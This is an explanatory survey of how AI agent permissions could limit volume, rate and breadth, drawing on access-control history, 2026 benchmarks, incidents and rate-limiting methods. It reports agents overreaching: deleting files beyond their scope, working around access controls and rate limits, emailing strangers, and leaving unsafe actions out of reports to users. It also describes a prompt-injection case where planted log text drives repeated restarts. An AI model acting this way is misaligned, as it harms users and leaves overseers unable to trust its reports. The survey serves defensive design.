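# Limits on Volume, Rate and Breadth in AI Agent Authorization

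## What a yes-or-no permission leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one. A tool call is a request for an outside system to read, write, send or pay. Before that system complies, software must decide whether the agent is allowed to make the request, which is called authorization. Most authorization systems decide only whether the agent may take a given kind of action. They don't limit how many times it may do so, how fast, or across how many people's records. Bank cards are a familiar exception, because the holder may withdraw only a limited amount of cash each day. Researchers and standards writers are now asking whether agents' permissions should include such limits too.

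### Who asks, for what, and who decides

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1970s tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder. They called the party that makes a request a principal, and treated it as the unit of accountability in a computer system. Their glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read as distinct from permission to write. So a request has a subject (who asks), an action (what the subject wants to do) and an object (the file, record or account to be acted on). The object's owner, or an administrator acting for the owner, writes the policy, and a program applies it to each request.

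Writing a separate rule for every subject and every object is impractical in a sizable company, so administrators group them. Under role-based access control, they attach permissions to a job, such as "support assistant", and whoever holds the job gets those permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds this role too coarse for judging single tool calls, because what a support assistant should see depends on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data. The standard advice for avoiding overly broad permissions is least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the permissions that its work requires.

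Programs on the web mostly show what they may do by presenting credentials called tokens. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing them. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard's next version, distinguishes four roles. A resource owner, such as a bank's customer, agrees to share some data. A client, such as a budgeting app, wants the data. An authorization server issues the client a token, and a resource server holds the data and provides it when the client presents the token. An AI agent using OAuth is a client. The token carries one or more scopes, short labels such as "read", which limit the types of resource the client can reach or its level of access.

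For limiting volume, when OAuth checks policy matters more than how its scopes are worded. The authorization server evaluates the policy only when it creates a new token. After that, the resource server only has to validate the token, and the client can keep requesting and receiving data until the token expires. The standard leaves the wording of scopes to whoever runs the authorization server, so a company could define a scope meaning "ten records at most", but the resource server would need a running count to enforce it, and OAuth does not provide one. Surapani and colleagues similarly object that ordinary scopes such as "files.read" do not limit the number of calls, list the documents the task concerns, or expire when the task is done.

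### One ticket, 40,000 customers

Suppose a retailer with 40,000 customers runs an agent that answers support tickets. The agent's grant, the permission the retailer has given it, is "read customer records", which covers every customer's details and orders. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent needs only her details and three of her orders.

The usual authorization decision is a function of three arguments:

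f(subject, action, object) = allow or deny

For this ticket, f(support agent, read, customer 18,204) = allow, which is correct. But f also returns "allow" for every other customer. It checks each request separately, and only the customer number changes, so the 40,000th request passes the same check as the first. A rule of this form is a binary permission, meaning that it allows or forbids a kind of action on a resource regardless of what has happened before.

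No amount of care in writing the policy gets around this. Take the rule "any one customer, but only one". If f allows each customer when the agent asks for that customer alone, then it allows all of them in sequence. The administrator can stop the sequence only by naming particular customers as off limits, and that is a different rule. To express the original one, the function needs a fourth argument:

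f(subject, action, object, history) = allow or deny

Here history is a record of what the subject has already done under the grant. D is the set of customers whose records the agent has opened so far. The rule allows the agent to read customer c's records if adding c to D leaves at most one member in D. The agent can reopen the first customer's records any number of times, because that customer is already in D, but the rule refuses a read of a second customer's records.

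The idea is older than AI agents. In *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary applied it to programs that a computer loads from elsewhere and runs. Their mechanism keeps a selective history of each program's requests and uses it to tell safe requests from potentially dangerous ones. The history can be selective because the check rarely needs a full log. For the refund ticket, a list of customer numbers is enough.

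*The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, by Brewer and Nash, sets out a mathematical theory of a policy used in finance. Sandhu (1992) explains the policy with the example of a new consultant, who may at first look at information about any company in the database. Once she has looked at bank A, the policy denies her every other bank, though she may still look at oil companies and insurers. A request to look at bank B that would have been allowed earlier is now denied because of what she has already done, even though the subject, action and object are the same. The policy is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but in effect it limits each consultant to one bank.

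### Volume, rate and breadth

A quantitative permission is a rule that also limits how much, how fast or how widely the subject may use an allowed action. These are separate measures. Volume is the total amount done under the grant, such as records read or dollars spent. Rate is the amount done per unit of time. Breadth is the number of distinct people, records, categories of data or systems that the agent touches. Three ways in which the support agent might spend its time, all of them within its binary permission, show how far the measures can come apart:

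| What the agent does | Volume | Rate | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the customer's details and three orders in one minute | 4 reads | 4 a minute | 1 customer |
| Gets stuck in a loop and rereads her details ten times a second for an hour | 36,000 reads | 600 a minute | 1 customer |
| Reads one new customer's details every minute for just under four weeks, renewing its token as it goes | 40,000 reads | 1 a minute | 40,000 customers |

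A rate limit would catch the loop at once but would never catch the slow copying of the whole customer base, which runs at a quarter of the speed of the legitimate run. A limit of one customer would stop the copying at the second record but not the loop, which exposes no new customers but might well slow the database for everyone else. Breadth also has more than one dimension. An agent that reads a single customer's saved cards, old complaints and delivery addresses has accessed several categories of data about one person.

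The gap affects actions as well as reading. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracking the risk that an agent accumulates during a task, describes an agent that has permission to restart a service. An attacker plants text in a log entry that induces the agent to restart it repeatedly. Each restart satisfies the policy, but together they keep the service down. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example without an attacker. A user authorizes an agent to buy one item, the shop's reply times out, and the agent tries again. If the original order went through, the user now owns two. The agent's credential was valid both times, but it contains no information about what the agent has already used up.

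Each of these is a cumulative violation, a breach made up of actions that were each permissible on their own. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), a draft extension of OAuth, lists valid actions at harmful volume among the threats it addresses. Surapani and colleagues observe that a call valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. They identify limits on what individually authorized accesses add up to as one of the two main gaps in the literature.

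### Why nobody had to write the limit down

Companies have lived with this gap in binary permissions for decades, largely because the people holding the permissions were slow. A clerk who spends thirty seconds on each record would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to get through 40,000 of them. An agent making ten calls a second would finish in 67 minutes. The clerk would also answer no tickets during those weeks, and a manager would presumably notice. The clerk would get bored, too, and would know that they could lose their job over what the access logs showed.

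According to Du and colleagues, conventional access control relies on three assumptions: most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter the rest, and people act at a limited rate whether their actions are right or wrong. Under those assumptions, an organization can reasonably grant privileges broad enough to do serious harm. Agents act at machine speed, and consequences do not deter them. They may also do things that are technically permissible but that a typical human user would rarely do, such as reading every customer's file to answer one refund request. The firm that runs the agent can still be fined or sued, but that puts pressure on the firm rather than the agent, and often after the records are gone.

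Ordinary software has always run at machine speed too, and companies have issued it tokens for years without counting every read. It differs from agents in having fixed code. A programmer can open the refund routine, see that it fetches one customer and her orders, and know that it will do the same tomorrow. According to Zhou and Zhang, an agent instead assembles its sequence of calls while it is running, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. As a result, nobody can tell in advance how many records it will fetch. Human limits restrained clerks, and source code restrained conventional programs. An agent with a clerk's permission and a program's speed has neither restraint, so any limit on quantity has to come from somewhere else.

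### Would a narrower permission do instead?

One response is that this is an argument for better binary permissions, and that counting is a clumsy substitute. On this view, the retailer's mistake was to grant access to 40,000 customers for a job that concerned one. It could instead have issued a token that covered only customer 18,204 and three named orders and expired in an hour. Surapani and colleagues describe several such designs, including just-in-time provisioning, in which the system grants authority only when a specific action needs it, and methods that derive a permission for each task from the user's request.

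For the refund ticket as described, the narrow token works better than counting. If the permission covers only n records, the agent's breadth can never exceed n, and no server has to keep a running count. The token also prevents the agent from opening the wrong customer's record, such as that of a celebrity or somebody's ex-husband, which a cap of one customer out of 40,000 would still allow. This protection depends on where the customer number comes from. If the ticketing system supplies it from the customer's login, the permission is reliable. If the agent works it out from the text of an email, the agent is in effect choosing its own permission, and Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can lead to a request for broader authority than the user intended.

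Narrowing a permission is difficult when nobody can tell beforehand which records the task needs. If the customer writes from an unfamiliar address, signs with only a first name, and says that her sister placed the order, someone has to search the records to find it. Or the task might be to find every customer whom the shop charged twice last Tuesday, in which case the list of records is known only once the task is done. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a basic difficulty of authorizing agents, because the plan is often incomplete when the task is delegated and the agent discovers what it needs only from intermediate results.

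They propose handling it in stages. The system explicitly authorizes limited exploration, the agent uses what it learns to look for a plan that fits within its existing grant, and it requests separate approval for any expansion. They also point out that the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. The support agent could write back and ask for the order number, which would add a day's delay but require no search.

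Staging is probably the right approach for many tasks, but it still requires counting. Permission to search is itself a binary permission over 40,000 people, and an agent that may run one search may run ten thousand. The approval step has a similar weakness. If a person approves every expansion, too many requests lead to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, as Surapani and colleagues note. If a program approves them, the agent can request a token for customer 1, then one for customer 2, and so on to the end of the list. Each token covers only one customer, so the program can notice the series only by tracking what it has already issued. The history argument therefore applies to the authorization server too.

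Some permissions cannot be narrowed any further. Permission to restart one named service, or to refund one named order, already covers a single action on a single object, and the harm comes from repeating that action twenty times. Making the token expire after a minute helps somewhat if a clerk holds it, but hardly at all if an agent does, because an agent can repeat the action many times within that minute.

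Designers can use both approaches together. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a "task contract" states which actions may affect which resources, with which arguments, and how many times. For an email, the contract specifies the recipient and the number of sends allowed. The user and the application each set their own list of permissions, with separate counters, and every action must satisfy both lists. If the user permits two sends and the application permits only one, the system rejects the second. A message that lists the same address twice counts as two sends.

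## How much more than the task needs agents take

Whether such counters are worthwhile depends on how often and by how much agents exceed what a task requires. Several research groups measured this in 2026, mostly by giving agents harmless requests with no attacker involved and comparing what the agents did with what the group had decided beforehand each request required. They reported rates from under 1% of runs to more than 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the groups decided what a task required and how hard they tried to tempt the agent.

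### Five tools where one would do

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, made the most direct measurement of excess. Their test covers eight domains that involve private data, including banking, healthcare and smart homes, with six tools in each. The banking tools return the checking balance, the savings balance, recent transactions, the holder's details, the cards on file and the saved payees. Two annotators worked out the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each of 240 requests. The authors then paraphrased the requests into precise, moderate and vague versions, 720 in all, and calculated a scope inflation ratio for each run:

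scope inflation ratio = tools the agent called / tools in the smallest sufficient set

A ratio of 3 means the agent called three times as many tools as it needed. An agent could score a perfect 1 by calling one wrong tool in place of the right one, so the paper also reports the share of required tools the agent called.

All seven models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, took more than the task needed, with average ratios from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3's low ratio probably doesn't reflect restraint, since it also missed about a fifth of the required tools. The excess is modest in absolute terms, at about 0.7 extra calls per request. The ratios look large partly because many requests need only one tool.

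The wording of the request made the biggest difference. The ratio stayed close to 1 for precise requests and rose to about 2.7 for vague ones. In one vague example, the user asks for an update on their finances, and the agent calls five of the six banking tools. According to the benchmark, it needed only the checking balance. That seems harsh, because the user may well want to hear about their savings too. The vague versions have the same "correct" answer as the precise ones, and the annotators counted only what the user's literal words entailed, so some of the 2.7 comes from how the benchmark defines what a task needs.

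Annotators imagined themselves as the user and judged whether they would have wanted the extra calls. Of 340 calls, they judged 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. They judged 93% unwanted when the request was precise and 64% when it was vague. The strict definition therefore exaggerates the problem, but even on vague requests the annotators wanted fewer than one in six of the extra calls. The accounts were made up, so real customers might mind more or less than the annotators did.

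### Why an agent would call the extra tool

Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain the pattern with a standard argument about the costs of two mistakes. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the request requires a certain tool. Leaving out a required tool costs M, and calling an unnecessary one costs E. The expected cost of leaving the tool out is pM, and the expected cost of calling it is (1 − p)E. The agent does better by calling the tool whenever

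pM > (1 − p)E

If r is the ratio M/E, this rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + r)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1, and the agent should call only tools that are more likely than not to be necessary. When an omission is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call, r is 9, and the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. A model could plausibly end up with a high r if its trainers rewarded complete answers and seldom looked at what it had read to produce them.

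The data fit this account. A vague request makes more tools look relevant, so more of them clear the threshold. Offering more tools raises the ratio at first, but it levels off at about 2 once there are 24 tools, because most of the additional ones are unrelated to the request. When related tools were added instead, the ratio reached 4.2 for two models on the less precise requests. Still, nobody measured r in any model, and the authors present the account as an interpretation calibrated afterwards. Other explanations would predict much the same results.

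For anyone writing permissions, it is more useful to know what brings the excess down. The average ratio across the seven models, without any special instruction, was 1.72. The authors tried five changes to the prompt:

| Instruction to the agent | Scope inflation ratio | Share of required tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the tools on this list (exactly the required ones) | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requests | 1.42 | 89% |
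| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| Restate the request before acting | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

(The last row looks worse than it is, because the benchmark records no tool call when the agent asks a question, and nobody answers it.)

A list of exactly the tools a request requires works best, but someone has to know beforehand which tools those are. Adding unnecessary tools to the list increased the number of excess calls roughly in proportion. This suggests that agents use access they don't need when they have it, so a grant that is only approximately right gives limited protection.

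The paper's own method, SelfAudit, needs no list. The prompt tells the agent to write down the tools it plans to call, point to the words in the request that justify each one, remove any it can't justify, and run the rest. In tests on four models with moderate and vague requests, the excess, measured by adding up the categories of personal data that the extra calls exposed, fell by 43%, from 2.26 to 1.29 per request. The share of required tools called also fell, from 94% to 89%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the removal step. Asking for justifications without that step increased the excess by 9%. SelfAudit is a partial remedy, because the ratio was still 1.68 with the full method, and it relies on the agent to check its own calls.

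### Whole records where two fields would do

OverAct scores a tool call the same whether it returns a single number or a person's entire medical history. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) examines the data that tool calls return. In one of its 1,182 cases, the agent needs two laboratory values. The database tool accepts either the names of those two fields or an asterisk, which returns the patient's complete record, including a national identity number and home address.

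The required scope was fixed before any model ran. It included an item of data only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, even if the item would have been useful as context or confirmation. This standard is strict, but every case has a narrow way to complete the task, so the agent never has to choose between privacy and finishing the job.

Ten agents were tested, and the share of cases in which they took sensitive data from outside the required scope ranged from 6.8% (Llama-3.2-3B) to 52% (Claude Sonnet 4). The Llama model completed only 54% of its tasks, and agents that finished more tasks tended to take out-of-scope data more often. A privacy instruction in the system prompt lowered the rate for all five agents it was tried on, but each stayed above half its original rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 48% to 36%. These percentages count cases in which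 the agent took anything from outside the scope, so they don't show how much it took.

Agents also send out more data than they need to. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, give the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and street address of a cancer hospital, though the service needs only the city. Li and Xu ran 20 everyday requests through GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained at least one unnecessary piece of sensitive data, and the average was about one per call.

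Li and Xu also give a much higher figure, about 3.7 unnecessary items per call, but it comes from simulated agents that fill in every optional field. The live figure is the better guide, though it comes from models that are now old and from requests that Li and Xu chose because they contained personal information.

### Extra messages and deleted files

Extra writes are often harder to undo than extra reads. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It lists the changes the user has authorized for each task, and a program counts any other change as a violation, except trivial ones such as marking a message as read. When asked to reply to a client's complaint, four of the eleven models also added a comment to the internal ticket about the same problem.

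Agents made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this. When two emails fit the description, for example, the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation, and models made such a change in 39% of runs with ambiguous requests. Without the ambiguous tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The 337 runs with violations averaged only about 1.25 unauthorized changes each, for a total of 421.

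To check the study's definition, three outside annotators who could see the whole task judged whether the user had authorized each of 106 changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. On the other 28, about a quarter of the total, they couldn't settle whether the agent had gone too far. A looser rule that counts only changes visible outside the organization halves the overall rate, to 7.6%.

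In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that write software. In one of their 500 scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder. Some agents delete the temporary files and also an old settings file that holds the only copy of the company's database password. Over about 7,500 runs, the rate of overstepping varied from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending mostly on the product the model ran in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with its permission gate disabled.

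Both products ran the same model, so the comparison suggests that controls outside the model can have a large effect. The products also differ in other ways, so the gate may not explain the whole gap. The evidence on instructions is less clear. In a hand-picked set of 76 scenarios, removing a paragraph stating what the user had consented to raised Claude Code's rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. In the larger and more varied set, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points.

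When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the automatic scorer's alarms were false, all of them from one type of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark built to draw out the same behaviour, reports it in 19.5% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs.

### What happens after an error

Most of these tests used working tools, but *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when tools fail. It gave agents simple jobs and simulated ordinary faults, such as a missing file, a web page that no longer exists, or a site that temporarily refuses further requests. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did or planned at least one thing that the authors rated as a medium or severe problem. Agents searched unrelated folders, scraped websites, emailed strangers and worked around access controls. They left about half of this behavior out of their final reports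 to the user.

The errors do seem to be responsible, since the same scoring flagged three behaviours, two of them minor, in 406 successful runs without errors. But the 64.9% includes false reports and weakened security settings as well as excess quantity. The choice of agent framework mattered here too. When a web page was missing, GPT-5 probed around the web in 83 of 120 runs with one framework and in none of 120 with another.

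Errors made runs take two to three times as many steps, and runs with unsafe behaviour were also longer on average. Jha and colleagues therefore considered stopping an agent once it exceeds a set number of steps for the task. In a preliminary analysis, this limit could not prevent unsafe behaviour without making agents much less useful, presumably because some agents need the extra steps to recover legitimately.

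Adding a limit to an agent's permissions creates another error for it to run into. In the scenario with the refusing website, a rate limit caused the error, and GPT-5 planned or attempted a way around the block in 44 of 72 runs. In one run, an agent that couldn't download a dataset tried an internet archive, a proxy service and the site's internal listings. It also found the owner's résumé, took an email address from it, and sent an unsolicited message asking for the file. The limit held at the original address, but the agent touched far more systems and personal data than the download would have involved.

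### More capable models

Several of these studies suggest that more capable models take more. In *Agent Meltdowns*, five of the thirteen types of unsafe behaviour became steadily more common as OpenAI's models became more capable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 13 models. Those that completed at least 90% of the tasks crossed an authorization boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. The Llama models did so in fewer than 18%, but they also finished far fewer tasks. The most common violation was collecting too much data early on. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background.

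These rates are high partly because of the study's design. Each of the 648 tasks includes an attractive but unauthorized shortcut, and Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took it. They call this a stress test and don't offer the rates as estimates for ordinary use. They do show that the overreach was usually avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without it on 86% of the tasks they analysed.

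*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models in any of these studies: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, tested in October. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The search displays one reservation but reports that two match. On tasks like this, 23 of 36 earlier agents acted on the displayed record in more than half of their runs. The three new models always opened the second record and never took the requested action. When the search didn't indicate a second match, these three models acted in at least 93% of runs, as they would with a single record.

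The new models are better at not acting on the wrong record, but they do this by reading more. The second reservation may belong to a different Sophia Silva. A limit of one customer per task would have stopped the agent from opening it, so the agent would have had to ask the user which flight she meant. The test doesn't show whether the new models collect less unnecessary data than the old ones when they read for other reasons.

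### Incidents outside the laboratory

Bulk harm appears mainly in accounts of real incidents. Jha and colleagues had one while setting up their study, when they asked an agent to fetch a text file that didn't exist from a researcher's website. The agent found the researcher's GitHub account, wrote a script to download every text file in the researcher's code repositories, and read them all. One contained a well-known set of safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account running the agent, and the episode eventually involved university administrators and campus security. The trouble came from reading all of the files, which required no special access.

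In September 2026 the coding agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). The user had told it to change only a test copy. The test copy contained a Windows junction, a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one, and the agent misread where the copy ended. SC Media UK gives the same cause in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

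This is probably the clearest case for a limit on volume. The agent was technically able to delete files, and a rule confining it to the test folder might also have failed if the software enforcing the rule had followed the same link. A cap on deletions applies wherever the files are. At the agent's average speed of about 466 files a second, a cap of 500 would have stopped it in just over a second.

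The case that gave Cross's article its title is weaker evidence. On November 4, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which Baude recovered from Dropbox's version history. Tom's Hardware also covered the loss in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Renumbering pages shouldn't require deleting notes, so a ban on deletion would have worked at least as well as a cap.

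A cap also has to limit the right quantity. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that used a database operation to erase the production database and backup of a company called PocketOS. Limiting the number of commands doesn't prevent such a loss if one command can remove a whole database.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products that address the problem, and calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents ran without trouble.

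### Mostly breadth

The benchmarks can't fill that gap, because they mostly measure breadth. OverAct counts distinct tools, so an agent that uses one tool to read 40,000 customers' records gets the same score as one that uses it to read a single record. PrivacyPeek and the coding tests record whether an agent overstepped in each run, so a run with one stray file counts the same as a run with thousands. *Agent Meltdowns* comes closest to measuring volume, with its comparison of steps. None of the main measures is a rate, so these studies offer little help in deciding how many requests per minute to allow an agent.

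The test environments are also too small for bulk harm to show up. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the whole mailbox, calendar and ticket store fits into the prompt, so there is no large customer database for an agent to copy. The typical excess in these studies is one extra tool or message, which a cap would miss unless it matched the task almost exactly. A looser cap would be meant to stop rare failures on the scale of the 48,000 files. Estimating how often those happen would require companies to publish figures from deployed agents on how many records each task touched and how many it needed.

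## Counting and pacing: units, rate limits and quotas

A company that wants to cap an agent before such figures exist has to decide what to count and over what period. Most products count calls, since every server already handles them one by one, but the number of calls is a poor guide to how much data an agent has taken. Suppose the retailer limits its support agent to 10 calls a minute. If each call returns one customer's record, copying all 40,000 takes 4,000 minutes, or 2.8 days, which gives somebody a chance to notice. But databases often return records in pages. With 100 records to a page, the agent can copy them all in 400 calls, or 40 minutes, without exceeding its limit.

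### The same work in seven units

The table compares answering one refund ticket with copying every customer record at 100 records a page. The assumed record size is 2 kilobytes, or about 500 model tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and the assumed refund is $40.

| Unit | One refund ticket | Copying every customer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 5 | 400 |
| Records read | 4 | 40,000 |
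| Distinct people | 1 | 40,000 |
| Data read | 8 kilobytes | 80 megabytes |
| Money paid out | $40 | $0 |
| Model tokens read | 2,000 | 20 million, or almost none |
| Irreversible changes | 1 (the refund) | 0 |

The copying involves 80 times as many calls as the ticket but 40,000 times as many people. A cap on people could therefore be a hundred times higher than the ticket requires and still protect all but 100 customers. The copying looks less harmful than the refund when measured in money or irreversible changes.

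A sensible limit on calls can still let an agent reach many records. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which proposes a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, limited each run in its experiments to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls, 100 steps and 2,100 seconds. Those caps may well stop runaway consumption, as intended, but an agent that handles 100 customer records per tool call could still reach 40,000 customers in one run.

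A cap on calls also needs a definition of a call. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, counts every tool call that reaches the environment. It separately logs calls that the agent's own software rejects first, such as calls to a tool that doesn't exist. Leaving out rejected calls is right for limiting exposure, because they reveal no records, but someone trying to detect an agent stuck in a loop would want to count them too.

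Counting records comes closer to measuring what the retailer cares about, but the size of a record depends on the database's design. One customer might be a single record or a dozen, depending on whether her addresses, cards and orders are stored together. Counting distinct people avoids this problem and measures breadth most directly. However, it requires keeping a list of customer numbers instead of a running count, and it counts a person with two accounts twice. It also ignores how much the agent reads about each person.

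Bytes are easy to measure, but the size of data has little to do with its sensitivity. The whole customer base in the table is about the size of a short phone video, while a database password fits into a few dozen bytes. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a software layer that runs agents and controls their access, counts bytes read and written alongside calls, processor time and memory. Counting these makes sense when the aim is to protect a machine.

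Model tokens mainly measure cost. In the copying example, the agent uses 20 million tokens if every record passes through the model, but almost none if it writes a short script that saves the pages to a file. Cost is still a real problem, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Limits in money are harder to enforce because the software doing the counting may not have the prices. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, keeps one budget in model tokens, tool calls and US dollars, and stops a run once any limited amount reaches zero. It deducts tokens and tool calls automatically, but the application has to report the dollars. Version 0.0.3 did not stop runs when the dollar budget ran out, which the developers fixed in the next version.

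Irreversible changes are probably the most important thing to limit and the hardest to count, because somebody has to classify each action beforehand. Deleting lecture notes, for example, is reversible only if Dropbox has kept an old version. A single action can also do enormous damage, like the one that erased PocketOS's database. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) gives the example of an agent that switches off a service with one call by setting the number of running copies to zero. The paper recommends a rule that inspects the request and rejects it if the number is zero. It also recommends sending changes through a system that keeps a history and can undo them, which leaves fewer irreversible changes to count.

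Each unit misses something, so designers tend to set limits in several at once. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains the reasoning as it applies to costs. Repeated retries show up in the number of requests, lengthy reasoning in model tokens, and a long research session as a connection that stays open while little passes through it. The same reasoning applies to harm, though the units would differ.

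### A trading agent's limits

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists six limits for an agent that trades shares: order value, position percentage, gross exposure, net exposure, daily loss, and the number of orders in a period. Shajari treats them as part of the agent's authority rather than its trading strategy, but doesn't explain why a trader would want all six.

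A maximum order value of $10,000 limits the size of each order but not the number of orders. Adding a limit of 20 orders a day caps the agent's purchases at $200,000 a day. All of that could go into one company, so the position percentage limits any single holding as a share of the portfolio. Exposure is the amount at risk in the market. If the agent holds $100,000 of shares that it expects to rise and has bet $95,000 on other shares falling, its net exposure is the difference, $5,000, and its gross exposure is the sum, $195,000. Net exposure can understate the risk because the agent could lose on both sides. The daily loss limit applies to losses that the other limits allow, but it takes effect only after the agent has lost money. If the agent holds $100,000 of a share that opens 10% lower, it has lost $10,000 before any check can run.

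Exposure is unusual among these quantities because the agent can reduce it. Selling shares, for example, frees up room for more purchases. But an agent can't unread a customer's record, so a limit on the disclosure of personal data has to apply to a running total.

Some of Shajari's limits apply to one action and others to many. Du and colleagues' system makes the same distinction when it extracts limits from a user's request. A per-action limit is the highest amount allowed in one call, while a total limit covers the number of calls or their combined amount. Confusing the two leaves a gap. In Shajari's illustrative policy, any order above $20,000 needs a person's approval, so an agent can buy $40,000 of shares in two equal orders without approval. AWS describes the same failure, in which each order in a series stays under the approval threshold and nothing compares the total with the budget.

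Treating the limits as authority also means they can change when the agent hasn't. In one of Shajari's simulated tests, the market entered conditions in which nobody had evaluated the agent. The system cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and withdrew its permission to trade, so that it could only propose orders. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the agent's authority. The test checks that a prototype applies its rules correctly, but offers no evidence that these are the right amounts.

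### Four ways to set a pace

A limit such as "50 actions an hour" can mean quite different things, depending on how the software measures the hour.

The simplest method is a fixed window. To enforce a limit of 50 actions an hour, the software counts each agent's actions, refuses any more once the count reaches 50, and resets the count to zero when the hour ends. Zuplo, which sells a gateway for managing calls to web services, offers a limit whose count restarts after each window, with a default of 60 minutes. With a fixed window, an agent can take 50 actions at 10:59 and another 50 at 11:00, or 100 in two minutes, without breaking the rule. Starting the window at the agent's first action instead of on the hour barely helps, because the agent can take one action at 10:00, 49 at 10:59 and 50 more at 11:00, which still makes 99 actions in two minutes.

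A sliding window removes the boundary by counting the actions an agent took in the 60 minutes before each new request. An agent that takes 50 actions at 10:59 can take no more until 11:59, and no 60-minute period contains more than 50 actions, whenever it starts. The drawbacks are that the software has to store up to 50 timestamps for each agent, and that an agent can still take all 50 actions at once.

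A token bucket limits bursts separately from the long-run pace. (The tokens in the name are units of allowance and have nothing to do with credentials or model tokens, so "credits" is clearer.) The bucket holds at most b credits and gains r credits per unit of time until it is full. Each action uses one credit, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. The software needs to store only the last balance and the time it was calculated. When a request arrives after a gap of length d, it computes

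new balance = min(b, old balance + rd)

At the start of any interval of length t, the bucket contains at most b credits, and at most rt more arrive before the interval ends. Every action uses one credit, so

actions in any interval of length t ≤ b + rt

With b = 10 and r = 50 an hour, the agent can take at most 11 actions in two minutes and 60 in an hour. This suits the support agent because its work comes in short bursts. It can make the refund ticket's four reads immediately, whereas a strict pace of one action every 72 seconds would spread them over more than three and a half minutes.

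A concurrency cap limits how many actions can be in progress at once. The software tracks only the current count, which goes up when an action starts and down when it finishes. If the cap is c and each action takes s seconds, the agent can complete about c/s actions a second, so a faster server lets it do more. With a cap of 5 and calls that take 50 milliseconds, the agent could read 40,000 customers' records in 400 seconds, at one record per call. As a limit on authority, a concurrency cap is useful mostly in emergencies, because no more than c actions are under way when somebody presses the stop button.

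The largest number of actions that each method allows is as follows:

| Method | In any two minutes | In any hour | In any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 50 an hour | 100 | 100 | 1,250 |
| Sliding window, 50 an hour | 50 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Token bucket, b = 50, r = 50 an hour | 51 | 100 | 1,250 |
| Token bucket, b = 10, r = 50 an hour | 11 | 60 | 1,210 |
| Concurrency cap of 5, one-second calls | 600 | 18,000 | 432,000 |

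Except for the concurrency cap, the methods differ greatly over two minutes but hardly at all over a day. The choice between them therefore helps control bursts but does little to limit total volume.

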